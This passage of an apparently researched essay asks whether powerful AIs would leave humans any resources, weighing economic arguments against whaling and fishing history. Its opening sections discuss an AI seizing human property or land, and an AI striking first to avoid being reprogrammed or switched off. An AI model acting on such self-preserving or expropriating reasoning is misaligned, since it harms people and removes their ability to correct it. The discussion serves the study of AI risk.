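He then considers a single AI that controls everyone and has no rivals. It faces the same inequality, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. This is the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, in which a ruler who profits from everyone's work harms himself by ruining them.

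Finally, Thompson considers an AI with only one chance to take anything. He adapts Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People can produce just enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more must then pay for it in advance, and will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. On this account, the worst outcome happens only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and it is impatient.

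But if humans produce nothing that the AI wants, both T and s are zero, and the condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ 1. In the model, δ is always less than 1, so the AI will take anything people own that has value to it, however patient it is.

Valuable land can have the same result even when people are productive. Suppose that, after driving the people out, the AI could earn another 35 a year by using their land. In the example, it would then get a larger first haul and 45 a year after the seizure, compared with 40 a year from skimming. Even a patient AI would therefore do better by driving people out. Moving elsewhere would help them only if a rival had some use for them.

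Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them through pollution, in which case they could pay it to stop. But people can't pay an AI if they have nothing it wants, so this doesn't rescue the argument.

### Legal rights and the gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and will want to reprogram it or switch it off if the AI's goals differ from the company's. The AI therefore has reason to strike first, and people who expect this have reason to strike before it does. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

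Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce an agreement not to exterminate the other side, because the victims of a breach would not be alive to sue. But courts can enforce billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. Both sides would then lose future profits if they fought. In their illustrative game, the total value available to both sides rises from 6,000 to 10,000 when they can trade repeatedly.

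They acknowledge that this fails if humans have nothing to offer. People could sell their resources to AIs for a while, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, human labour would have to stay valuable. Whether it did would depend on what the AIs were short of. An AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to do the work itself and take over the power supply, because keeping people alive uses energy. Superintelligences competing for the Sun's light would probably be short of energy.

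The damage from fighting could still deter an AI that wanted nothing from humans. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each more than that. People who were losing could also wreck what the AI hoped to capture.

Salib and Goldstein concede that a sufficiently powerful AI could win a conflict quickly, with little risk or damage. Rights would make no difference to such a system. Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs. It helps later only if the peace it creates outlasts the balance of power.

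### A property system that AIs need for themselves

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), tries to make an argument that doesn't depend on humans being useful. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's private and state property, which he values at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would start to worry about being next. People who expect to lose their property also stop working and investing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized factories and farmland, though world war and civil war were also damaging the economy in those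 years.

Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would have similar worries about robbing humans. If several generations of AIs coexisted and the most capable took everything from humans because humans were no longer useful, the weaker AIs would see that they could be next. Even a useful AI might expect newer models to make it obsolete, and would want to keep its savings when they did. If these worries kept AIs from robbing humans, humans could live off their land and shares without doing any work that an AI valued.

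Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the AIs couldn't agree to rob only those who were useless. Assadi answered that any AI might eventually fall into that group. But an AI might be able to stay useful by upgrading itself, which Filan thought would be easier for software than for people. Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Once one had, the others would have less of a system left to protect. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another.

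A property system can also rob one group while continuing to work for everyone else. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson encouraged. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the later wars were costly. He may be right about the costs, but white Americans did not stop buying land and building farms for fear that the government would remove them next. They could see a clear line between themselves and the tribes, and AIs might see an equally clear line between themselves and humans.

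Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case where taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. In his telling, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. The British found no central authority to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fighting, and the British eventually sent the surviving Tasmanians to an island penal colony, where most of them died. Assadi notes that parts of this history are disputed, including how much technology the Tasmanians had lost. He also mentions a surviving community descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

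Assadi says this case differs from the future he expects because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never belonged to the same property system. He hopes AIs will develop gradually and join human institutions while they still need human help. But he accepts that the gap in ability could eventually become just as large. In that case, his argument depends entirely on shared rules surviving long after one side has lost the power to defend them. He puts the risk of extinction or something similar at about 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

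To protect Earth, those property rules would have to forbid harm done as a by-product of other activity, as well as protecting ownership. A family's title to its farm would be worthless if a Dyson swarm blocked the Sun, even if the swarm never touched the land. Some of the AIs would also have to be willing to enforce the ban on such harm against the others.

### Questions that history can help to answer

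Historical cases can show whether low profits, mild goodwill and shared rules have protected anything when stronger parties competed for it, but not how much an AI would care about anyone. The opposing views differ on the following questions.

| Question | Expected answer if something is usually spared | Expected answer if rivals eventually leave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Did hunters stop while enough animals remained for the species to recover? | Yes, because falling catches drove them out | No, or only until hunting became cheaper |
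| Did distance and difficulty go on protecting a resource after technology improved? | Often, unless governments paid people to continue | Only until someone could reach it cheaply |
| Did rivals claim land that they believed to be worthless? | Seldom, since it offered them no profit | Often, to keep one another out or in case it became valuable |
| When poor land became valuable, did the people living there keep it? | Sometimes, through their usefulness, their legal title or the goodwill of the stronger side | Only if someone with power cared about them |
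| Did rivals keep an agreement to leave a place alone once breaking it would have paid? | Yes, if each had more to lose from a renewed contest | No, because the lack of profit had been protecting the place all along |

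## Whether whaling stopped when whales became scarce

For more than three centuries, anyone with a ship and a crew could hunt whales at sea and keep what they caught. Several nations competed, and harbour masters and captains recorded much of the catch. This makes whaling a good test of whether hunters stop once the remaining animals are too few to pay for a voyage. Some fleets did stop, but better ships and weapons let later fleets continue until fewer whales remained. In the twentieth century, whalers killed rare whales long after hunting only those whales would have lost money.

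### Bowheads near Spitsbergen

Bowhead whales were easy to hunt because they were slow and docile, floated when dead and gathered in narrow stretches of open water between ice floes. Each yielded oil and whalebone, the flexible plates that bowheads use to strain food from the water. From 1611, Dutch, British and other European crews hunted them from shore stations on Spitsbergen, an Arctic island north of Norway. After 1650 the Dutch hunted mainly from ships, which could follow the whales beyond the reach of the stations, along the ice towards Greenland.

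Nobody counted the whales at the time. Allen and Keay (2006), in *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911*, worked backwards from the number that whalers caught. Where catch records were missing, they estimated the catch from the number of ships or the amount of oil that reached the market. By their count, whalers landed about 120,500 bowheads from this stock. They then looked for a starting population that could have supplied this catch and still left 1,000 adults in 1911. Their equation for the number of adults in the following year is

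pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + 0.07pₜ₋₁₅[1 − (pₜ₋₁₅/M)²·⁴] − 0.05pₜ − 1.2hₜ,

where p is the number of adults and h is the number landed. The second term adds young whales, which take 15 years to mature and survive less often in a crowded population. (M sets how much crowding matters.) The third term removes the 5% of adults that die naturally each year, and the last allows for two whales killed and lost for every ten landed.

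Allen and Keay estimate that there were about 52,500 adult bowheads in 1611. Earlier estimates ranged from about 24,000 to 46,000, but Allen and Keay point out that the lowest are too small to explain the large catches that came later. Their own estimate depends most on how fast bowheads multiply, which they assume is at most 2% a year. With a maximum of 5%, the starting population would have been about 33,000, and with 1%, about 65,000.

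By one estimate, hunting could remove at most about 535 whales a year without shrinking the stock. In the 1680s, whalers killed about 1,500 a year. Hunting sometimes eased when European wars kept the Dutch fleet at home, but the stock had only one long recovery, from 1719 to 1737. It began when the Dutch sent part of their fleet to Davis Strait, west of Greenland, and ended as British competition grew.

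Allen and Keay (2001), in *The First Great Whale Extinction*, blame the final collapse on a rapid rise in British productivity after 1750. In the fishery model, ships that catch more for the same cost can break even with fewer whales left, so they keep hunting after others have given up. This is roughly what happened. The Dutch abandoned whaling in 1803, when about 7,900 adult whales remained, while the British continued until 1828, when only about 1,100 were left. Productivity may not explain the whole difference, since the Dutch were at war with Britain from 1803 and the British government paid its whalers bounties for much of this period.

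The figure for 1828 is also less certain than the one for 1611. Allen and Keay had to guess how many bowheads were left in 1911. Changing that guess to 100 or 5,000 changes the 1611 figure by about 1% at most, but it would change the 1828 figure, which is only about a thousand, by much more.

Regular hunting ended in 1828, but the whales did not recover. Ships looking for seals, walrus and other whales still killed bowheads when they met them. Because bowheads take long to mature, a small population in the model grows by only about 1% a year, or 11 whales for a population of 1,100. Crews had to land only about ten a year to cancel that growth. In 1911 a British whaler spent a whole season off east Greenland without seeing a bowhead, and between 1940 and 1990 there were 37 confirmed sightings between Greenland and Spitsbergen.

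An owner might not have saved the whales either. In *Saving the Whales* (2004), Allen and Keay asked whether a regulator who cared only about the profits of the early Dutch industry would have preserved the stock. Under assumptions that fisheries economists often make, the regulator would have preserved it and raised profits. But Allen and Keay consider those assumptions implausible for this industry. Under more realistic ones, no policy could have done both.

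This could happen because a herd that grows by 2% a year is a poor investment if its owner could sell the oil and lend the money at 4%. Leaving whales alive also makes the others easier to find, but that benefit may be too small to make up the difference. The sole owner in the fishery example kept 55,000 animals partly because the calculation left out interest. Ownership alone may therefore not protect a slow-growing resource unless the owner values it for more than the money it brings.

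### American whalers and the arrival of petroleum

Whalers in the southern hemisphere began with another slow species that came close to shore. According to *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales*, the southwestern Atlantic once held about 48,000 to 70,000 right whales, but they had collapsed as a population by 1830. By then American crews were hunting sperm whales in every ocean. They boiled blubber on board, so a ship could stay at sea for two or three years instead of returning to port with each load. In the late 1840s, about 750 of the world's roughly 900 whaling ships were American.

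Yun (2025), in *Navigating the Commons*, assembled records of 1,060 American whaling firms from 1804 to 1909 and used them to estimate a model of the industry. In the model, each firm decides every year whether to quit and, if it stays, whether to buy or sell ships. It bases these choices on its size and skill, the total size of the fleet and the state of the whale stock. Outsiders decide whether to enter. Yun then estimated the costs of entering, leaving and changing size that best explained what firms did.

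The average ship caught about 25 whales a year in the 1820s but only 12 in the 1850s, even though whaling technology was improving by about 1.4% a year. Yun estimates that each 1% fall in the whale stock cut a firm's catch by about 5.2%. The stock fell by 14% between 1820 and 1850, enough to reduce catches by 54%. Crowding from the growing fleet reduced them by another 11%.

If catches always fell this steeply, whales would have been well protected. Boats in the fishery example gave up with a tenth of the animals left, whereas with Yun's estimate they would give up with 64% still alive. But Yun's stock figure combines sperm whales with all the baleen whales, including bowheads and blue whales. Whalers had probably thinned their favourite species and grounds much more than the total suggests, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far they could reduce any one species or ground.

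Although catches halved, yearly revenue per ship rose from about $13,000 to $17,000 in 1880 dollars, because the price of sperm oil tripled. The price rose mainly because American industry was expanding and needed more oil for lamps and machinery. Scarcity contributed little. Yun estimates that buyers cut their purchases by 4.3% when the price of whales rose by 1%, so a 1% fall in supply would raise the price by only about 0.23%. Scarcity alone would therefore have reduced hunters' revenue.

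Owners also had trouble leaving. Between 1845 and 1859, adding 300 tons of shipping cost a typical firm about $146,000, while getting rid of 300 tons brought in nothing on average. The fishery model predicts that open access will reduce profits to zero, but Yun finds that American whaling firms as a group did worse, losing about $48 million before 1860 because so many of them had entered and expanded.

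Yun calculates that a tax on each whale, combined with a yearly charge on each firm, would have slowed the depletion and more than tripled the industry's total value to whalers, buyers and the government. No government imposed such a tax, which would have peaked around 1850 at about $440 per whale, nearly a third of a whale's value.

It is less clear whether whales were becoming scarce everywhere. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, estimate that whalers killed between 184,000 and 331,000 sperm whales from 1805 to 1900, or 8–18% of an original population of 1.8 to 2.4 million. They converted barrels of sperm oil into whales, added an allowance for those that escaped and died, and scaled up the American total to include other countries. The average whale yielded as much oil at the end of the period as at the beginning. If hunters had seriously thinned the population,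 they should have been catching younger and smaller whales.

These starting figures may be too high. Yun's estimate for sperm and baleen whales together begins at about 1.5 million, below the lowest figure Davis and colleagues use for sperm whales alone. If the population was smaller, whalers killed a larger share of it. Even so, most sperm whales seem to have survived the nineteenth century.

Petroleum caused much of whaling's decline. Drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, and by 1861 whale oil that cost 60 cents to produce sold for 40 cents. The Civil War also disrupted whaling, but the industry never recovered, and by the end of the century its output had fallen to the level of the early 1800s. According to an opinion piece from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), markets saved the whales after subsidies had endangered them.

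That account is reasonable for sperm whales in the late nineteenth century, but not for whales in general. Petroleum could not replace the whalebone used in corsets, so commercial hunting of bowheads remained profitable until the early twentieth century, by which time they were close to extinction. An international convention banned the hunting of bowheads and right whales in 1931, after the trade had failed.

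### Blue whales in the Southern Ocean

Blue and fin whales were plentiful, but crews in rowing boats had mostly left them alone. The whales swam too fast to catch and usually sank when killed, so hunting them was unprofitable. In the later nineteenth century, Norwegian whalers introduced steam-powered catcher boats, harpoon cannons and pumps that filled dead whales with air to keep them afloat. Chemists also learned to harden whale oil into fat for soap and margarine, which created a new market for it.

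Modern whaling in the Antarctic began in 1904 at the island of South Georgia. Clapham (2016) reports that whalers there had killed more than 18,000 humpbacks by 1915, when almost none remained. They had also killed more than 39,000 blue whales by 1936, and the local population crashed. Whales that fed far out at sea were fairly safe for about 20 years, because catcher boats had to tow their catch to a shore station. In 1925 the first factory ship with a stern slip, a ramp for hauling whole whales on board, arrived in the Antarctic. Fleets could then process whales anywhere in the Southern Ocean.

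According to Sremba, Hancock-Hanser and colleagues (2012), in *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA*, Antarctic blue whales numbered between 235,000 and 307,000 before the hunt. By 1972 fewer than 400 remained, with a plausible range of 150 to 840. *Return of large fin whale feeding aggregations to historical whaling grounds* estimates that whalers killed more than 700,000 southern fin whales between 1904 and 1976, from a population that began at around 325,000 and was replenished by births.

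| Whales | Before heavy hunting | Afterwards | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowheads near Spitsbergen (adults) | 52,500 | 1,100 in 1828 | 2% |
| Sperm whales | 1.8–2.4 million | 1.5–2.2 million in 1900, ignoring births | 82–92% |
| Southern fin whales | 325,000 | 3,000–6,500 in 1976 | 1–2% |
| Antarctic blue whales | 235,000–307,000 | Under 400 in 1972 | Under 0.2% |

By 1998 the number of Antarctic blue whales had risen to about 2,280. In *Satellite tag derived data from two Antarctic blue whales*, Andrews-Goff, Bell and colleagues (2022) give that as the latest assessment, with growth of 7–8% a year, and mention that a new one was due to begin in 2024. If the population has kept growing at 7.3% a year, the projected number for 2026 is about 16,000, which is still less than a tenth of the original number.

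### Why ships killed the last blue whales

If 400 blue whales were left in the Southern Ocean, there would be about one for every 50,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Denmark. A business hunting only these whales would have had no hope of making a profit. Blue whales are still hard to find. In 2013, Andrews-Goff and colleagues had to track them by sound across the ocean, and tagged only two.

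Whalers did not have to search for blue whales because they were already hunting fin whales in the same waters, and a blue whale was worth more. Ecologists call this opportunistic exploitation, in which hunters pursuing a common species also take a rare one when they come across it. Oceanoculus' *How to hunt a species to extinction* explains that the rare species can then decline further even when hunting it alone would be unprofitable.

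The common species has the same effect as a subsidy in the fishery model, because it pays part of the cost of the voyage. If it pays the whole cost, the ship has no reason to stop, and the crew will kill any rare animal they meet that is worth more than the effort of killing and processing it. This continues only while the common species lasts, so a common species that breeds quickly is especially dangerous to a rare one. *Multiple co‐occurring bioeconomic drivers of overexploitation can accelerate rare species extinction risk* found this in a model of hunting for ground pangolins, scaly African mammals that traders prize. Pangolins were most likely to die out when rarity also raised their price. Whale oil competed with many other oils and fats, so this price effect probably added little to the danger for blue whales.

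Allen and Keay describe the same thing happening to the last bowheads near Spitsbergen. The explanation is plausible for blue whales, since large-scale hunting of fin whales continued into the 1970s, but nobody knows how many of the last blue whales died in chance encounters.

Some fleets also kept whaling for reasons that had little to do with profit. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway had all left Antarctic whaling by the end of the 1960s, as poor catches made it harder to cover their costs. Japan and the Soviet Union stayed. Soviet fleets had to meet state production targets, which were often high, and could keep operating at a loss. As with the Dutch and the British in the Arctic, the remaining fleets kept hunting whales after others left.

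### Quotas, false reports and the moratorium

Whaling nations had agreed to limit the hunt long before this, in a 1946 convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The IWC set quotas, minimum sizes, seasons and closed areas. For years it counted the Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or two and a half humpbacks. The quota therefore limited the total catch without protecting the rarest species. At first all the fleets shared a single quota, so each tried to catch as much as possible before the others used it up.

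The IWC protected Antarctic blue whales in 1964, but the Soviet Union kept killing them illegally until 1973. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) estimates that Soviet fleets around the world made 178,811 unreported catches over about 30 years, beginning in 1948. Two of these fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in two seasons. The true figures became known only after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia declassified the industry's internal reports.

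Ivashchenko and Clapham checked Japan's figures for sperm whales in the North Pacific against the secret Soviet records. The IWC's minimum length was 11.6 metres, which few females reached. In 1968 and 1969, 97% of the females that Japanese factory fleets reported killing were long enough to be legal. In the Soviet records for the same two years, under 7% of females were. Even when fleets from both countries hunted in the same area in the same month, the Japanese reported finding far more large females.

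In 1972 the IWC began placing independent observers on factory ships. In 1973 and 1974, only about 12% of the females in the Japanese catch reached the old minimum length. Most of the large females are unlikely to have disappeared in four years. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that the Japanese whalers had been systematically falsifying their reports, and that observers made this much harder. Observers still missed some violations, partly because one person could not watch the deck all day and night.

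The IWC set the quota for southern fin whales to zero in 1976, and a moratorium on all commercial whaling took effect in 1986. The moratorium still stands in 2026, but Norway hunts minke whales under a formal objection, Iceland has issued permits under a reservation, and Japan left the IWC in 2019 and hunts commercially in its own waters. These hunts kill hundreds of whales a year, whereas fleets in the 1930s killed tens of thousands.

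### What kept some whales alive

Some hunts ended because finding the remaining whales cost too much, as the fishery model predicts. The clearest case is Spitsbergen, where the British stopped in 1828 although no law required them to. But by then 98% of the adult whales were gone, and occasional kills may have been enough to prevent a recovery. Search costs cannot explain the survival of Antarctic blue whales during the period when catches of other species covered the cost of the voyages.

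The argument that substitutes reduced whaling is strongest for sperm whales. Whaling shrank soon after petroleum arrived because oil prices fell, and most sperm whales were still alive at the time. But the protection was temporary. Once whalers had better ships and new uses for the oil, they killed more than 760,000 sperm whales in the twentieth century, over twice the highest estimate for the nineteenth.

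Legal protection probably helped the blue whale most, but only after inspection began and the Soviet hunt ended. Blue whale numbers kept falling during the first years of protection on paper and only began to grow after those two changes. *Intra‐season variations in distribution and abundance of humpback whales* reports that some Southern Ocean humpback populations are close to their original size, and *Unreported catches, impact of whaling and current status of blue whales* puts the number of blue whales off Iceland at about 3,000 in 2015, six times as many as in 1989. The effect of the law is hard to isolate because whaling was becoming less profitable at the same time. Biology may also have mattered, since bowheads breed more slowly than blue whales.

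Blue whales survived partly by chance, though nobody can measure how much it mattered. Only a few hundred were left, and another season or two of illegal hunting might have killed most of them. Their DNA suggests that the survivors were genetically varied. Sremba and colleagues examined DNA that passes only from mother to calf, and estimated that 72 distinct maternal lines survive today. Unless some of those lines arose by later mutation, at least 72 females must have survived the hunting.

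No species of great whale died out, which fits the view that hunters stop before the last animal. In most other respects, whaling supports the view that rivals eventually leave very little. Each new technique let whalers reach whales that distance or speed had protected, and less restrained fleets kept hunting after others had quit. The main exception was the sperm whale in the nineteenth century, which fared better largely because of an unrelated event, the discovery of petroleum in Pennsylvania.

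The recovery of whales since the 1970s shows that rivals can also agree to stop hunting and keep to the agreement, at least when inspectors are watching. But it is weak evidence that they would leave a valuable resource alone, because whale oil no longer has an important use and Norway's whalers have for years caught far fewer minkes than their government allows.

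## Whether distance and depth protected fish

Distance protected the whales of the Southern Ocean until factory ships arrived. It also protected many fish, while deep water, ice or rocks that tore nets protected others. *Global trends in world fisheries* (2005) argues that when fishing was sustainable in the past, it was usually because people couldn't reach a large part of the stock, and rarely because of policy. If that is right, fish should have become less safe each time a new machine made them cheaper to reach.

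### Machines that opened the refuges

Industrial fishing began around 1880 with British steam trawlers, which dragged a net along the seabed. They soon thinned the flatfish near the coast and moved out into the North Sea, then south to Spain and Portugal and north to Iceland. In the fishery model, distance raises c, the cost of running a boat for a season, while engines lowered that cost. Spoilage also limited how far boats could go, because a crew without a freezer had to head home before its earliest catch went bad. Refrigeration removed that limit after the Second World War. Today some boats stay at sea for months or years, while tankers refuel them and cargo ships collect their frozen catch.

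Other inventions raised q, the share of the fish that a boat catches in a season. Fishing fleets adopted sonar, radar and LORAN, which navies had used in the war. Crews used sonar to find fish and LORAN, a radio navigation system that preceded GPS, to return to the same place. Stronger engines could haul heavier nets from deeper water.

On rough ground, q had been close to zero because a net that snagged on rocks caught little and might be lost. Trawlers then began to carry heavy rollers that rode over obstacles. Where the seabed was still too rugged, crews used longlines, which carry many baited hooks. According to *Man and the Last Great Wilderness*, crews in the Southern Ocean now catch toothfish with longlines more than 2,000 metres down. Crews fishing off Chile and New Zealand also hauled up animals from methane seeps (places where gas leaks from the seabed) before scientists knew the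 seeps existed. When scientists explored the seeps, they found signs of extensive damage, a by-product harm of the fishing.

### How far and how deep fishing spread

Swartz, Sala and colleagues (2010), in *The Spatial Expansion and Ecological Footprint of Fisheries (1950 to Present)*, measured the spread by asking how much plant growth each year's catch had required. In the sea most of this growth is microscopic algae. They assumed that each step up the food chain passes on a tenth of what it receives. A catch of C tonnes therefore needs about

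C × 10ᴸ⁻¹

tonnes of algae, where L is the animal's level in the food chain and algae are level 1. A tonne of fish at level 4 needs 1,000 tonnes.

One study divided the ocean into about 180,000 squares, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and counted a square as exploited once producing the fish caught there required more than 10% of the algae that grew in it. By the mid-1990s, a third of the ocean and two-thirds of the continental shelves, the shallow seabed around the continents, had passed that threshold. Newly exploited grounds lay on average about 0.8 degrees, or roughly 90 kilometres, further south each year. The yearly catch grew from 19 million tonnes in 1950 to 87 million in 2005.

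The new grounds were also poorer. Between 1961 and 1995 the catch grew 2.4-fold while the exploited area grew nearly fourfold, so the catch per square kilometre fell by more than a third. Farmers doubled their output over the same years with only 10% more land. By the late 1990s fleets were opening fewer new grounds because few profitable ones were left. The exact boundaries of the exploited area are uncertain because Swartz and colleagues had to infer where much of the catch came from, using each species' range and the agreements that let foreign fleets into national waters.

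*Far from home* (Tickler, Meeuwig and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser test, which counts a square as fished once boats take any catch there. By that measure, fishing covered 60% of the ice-free ocean in 1950 and about 90% by 1970. Together, the two studies suggest that fleets reached most of the ocean within about 20 years and fished much of it heavily only later. The average distance from port to fishing ground has doubled since 1950, while the catch per 1,000 kilometres travelled has fallen from more than 25 tonnes to about 7.

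Fishing also went deeper. Watson and Morato, in *Fishing down the deep*, estimate that the average fishing depth has increased by 62.5 metres per decade, or about 350 metres since 1950. Earlier estimates were only about a fifth as large because they counted only switches from shallow species to deep ones, while Watson and Morato also counted crews who followed the same species into deeper water. Fishermen in southern and eastern Spain, interviewed for *Assessing Fishing and Marine Biodiversity Changes Using Fishers' Perceptions*, remembered starting their careers at an average depth of 100 metres and now work at 200.

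Deep water had protected fish that were especially vulnerable to fishing. Many deep-sea species grow slowly, mature late and spawn rarely, so, like bowhead whales, they recover slowly.

### How many stocks are overfished

According to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, FAO calls a stock overfished when it weighs less than 80% of the amount that would support the largest sustainable catch. In the fishery model, a population at half its natural size gives the largest catch, so the threshold is 40% of natural size. In the worked example that is 40,000 animals, four times the zero-profit stock. An overfished stock can therefore still be large, and the figures measure how much fishing has reduced stocks, not how many species are near extinction.

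In FAO's 2026 assessment, 37.6% of stocks are overfished, up from 35.5% in its previous report. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, attributes part of the rise to a change in FAO's method (*Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026*). The larger stocks are in better condition, and 72.6% of the fish landed in 2023 came from stocks that were not overfished (Farming News, *FAO: Global fisheries and aquaculture production reaches new highs*). Wild catches have been flat for decades, and fish farms have supplied nearly all the growth in production since the late 1980s.

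### Why scarce fish can stay cheap to catch

The zero-profit stock protects fish only if they become more expensive to catch as they become scarce. The cod off Newfoundland, known as northern cod, are an example of how this condition can fail.

Europeans had fished off Newfoundland since the early sixteenth century, mostly near the shore in summer. In winter the cod gathered in deep water near the edge of the continental shelf, where small boats couldn't reach them. In the 1950s freezer trawlers from Europe began to fish there, and the yearly catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of most of the grounds in 1977 and excluded most foreign boats, but its own fleet kept fishing. By 1992 so few cod were left that the government closed the fishery.

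Burgess and colleagues cite work by Rose and Kulka (1999), which found that the catch for a given amount of fishing rose as the cod declined, when it would have been expected to fall. The remaining fish had crowded together. Suppose 100,000 fish live in 100 equal patches of sea, with 1,000 in each. If numbers fall to 10,000 and the survivors gather in ten patches, a crew that knows where those patches are still finds 1,000 fish in each. If they gather in five, the crew finds 2,000 in each.

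This can be stated in terms of β, the percentage by which a boat's catch falls when the population falls by 1%. If the area that the fish occupy shrinks by s% at the same time, the number of fish per square kilometre falls by only about (1 − s)%. For boats that search at random,

β = 1 − s.

Skilled crews do better than random search, so β is usually even lower. When s is greater than 1, β is negative, and each boat catches more as the fish disappear. At a steady price there is then no zero-profit stock, because a fishery that is profitable at the start becomes more profitable until the fish run out or stop crowding together. Anyone who judged the stock by boats' catches would also think it was growing.

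Most sea fish don't crowd together this much. Among 142 fished populations of marine fish and invertebrates, Burgess and colleagues found a median s of 0.03, and s exceeded 0.5 in only eight. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna had the highest values, above 1. But boats' catches still fall more slowly than the population even where its range barely shrinks. In 39 aquatic populations where researchers had measured β directly, the median was 0.56. In the worked example, where boats stop once their catch falls to a tenth of its first level, a β of 0.56 would leave about 1,600 animals instead of 10,000.

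The two effects multiply. One study of Atlantic cod found that catches fell only half as fast as the number of fish per square kilometre. If the cod's range also shrank by 0.5% for each 1% fall in numbers, β would be 0.25, and boats in the example would keep fishing until ten of the original 100,000 animals remained.

Northern cod did not die out. Burgess and colleagues say only that crowding may have contributed to the collapse, and unusually cold water may also have killed many cod. But falling catches did not stop the boats in time to prevent the collapse. Fishing ended when the government closed the fishery, and Canada reopened a small commercial fishery only in 2024.

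### Fishing the high seas at a loss

The high seas, which lie outside any country's control, cover 64% of the ocean's surface but supply about 6% of the catch. They are far from port and most of their water is unproductive, so any protection fish get from the cost of catching them should last longest there.

Sala, Mayorga and colleagues (2018), in *The economics of fishing the high seas*, estimated whether high-seas fishing is profitable. They used satellite signals to follow at least 3,620 fishing vessels through 2016. They estimated each vessel's fuel costs from its size, engine and speed, then added wages and other costs. They compared the total with the value of the 2014 catch, after adjusting the amount of fishing to that year's fuel prices.

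The catch was worth $7.6 billion and cost between $6.2 billion and $8.0 billion to land. Before subsidies, the fleets together made between a loss of $0.4 billion and a profit of $1.4 billion. Governments gave them $4.2 billion. Even with this help, fishing loses money in much of the area fished.

| Assumptions | Share of the fished high seas that loses money |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and the lowest estimate of wages | 19% |
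| Subsidies and higher wages | 30% |
| No subsidies and higher wages | 54% |

Tuna boats mostly made money without subsidies, but squid boats and deep-sea trawlers mostly did not. About a third of national deep-sea trawling operations lost money even after subsidies.

These are estimates for a single year, and wages account for most of the uncertainty. Fuel prices fell by about half after 2014, which may have raised profits by as much as $720 million. The 54% also depends on the amount of fishing at the time. If subsidies ended, some boats would leave, the fish would recover and a smaller fleet might break even on the same grounds, in which case less than 54% of the area would become a refuge again.

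Some apparent losses may not be real. Sala and colleagues suggest that owners may conceal part of their catch, pay crews little or nothing, or earn most of their money in national waters. But governments also have reasons to send boats where fishing doesn't pay. Japan expanded its fleet after the war to feed its people. China built distant-water ships from the 1990s as returns at home declined. Chinese and Russian fleets have fished in Antarctic waters partly for foreign-policy reasons.

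Johnston blames the worst collapses on subsidies rather than on open access itself, and evidence from the high seas partly supports him. Tickler and colleagues found that countries that pay larger subsidies also fish further from home. Some of that link could run the other way, since a fleet that travels further burns more fuel and so collects more in fuel subsidies. But subsidies can't explain the whole expansion. Steam trawlers spread because they caught more fish, and tuna boats would cross the ocean without public money. Even if Johnston is right, remote places aren't much safer when the governments competing for the fish are the ones paying the subsidies.

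### What the WTO agreement changed

In 2018 governments worldwide spent an estimated $35.4 billion on fishing subsidies. *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline* classifies $22.2 billion of this as increasing fleets' capacity to fish. In 2022 members of the World Trade Organization adopted an agreement to limit such payments, and it came into force in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, and for fishing overfished stocks unless the country has measures in place to rebuild them. It also bans subsidies for fishing on the high seas, but only where no regional fisheries organisation has authority.

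The agreement leaves most payments for fuel and new boats legal, and members put off the wider question of excess fleets until later talks. One proposal was to ban all subsidies for fishing outside a country's own waters. The ban's effect would depend on which boats it covered. *SubsidyExplorer*, a computer model of reform proposals, identifies 2,144 vessels that did at least 95% of their fishing on the high seas in 2018, and 4,075 that did at least 5% there. The first group accounts for about 16% of the world's industrial fishing effort and the second for about 34%.

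By December 2026 the agreement had been in force for little more than a year, which was too short for depleted fish to recover or for owners to scrap many ships. Its main achievement so far has been to get governments to accept that subsidizing a fishing fleet can breach trade rules.

### Where coastal states took control

Coastal states have done more to limit open access by claiming the sea. Iceland forced British trawlers out of its waters in a series of disputes between 1958 and 1976 known as the Cod Wars. Other countries declared their own zones during the 1970s, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea recognised a coastal state's exclusive right to the fish within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of its shore. These zones cover about a third of the ocean and supply more than nine-tenths of the catch, so the waters that governments left open are the less productive ones.

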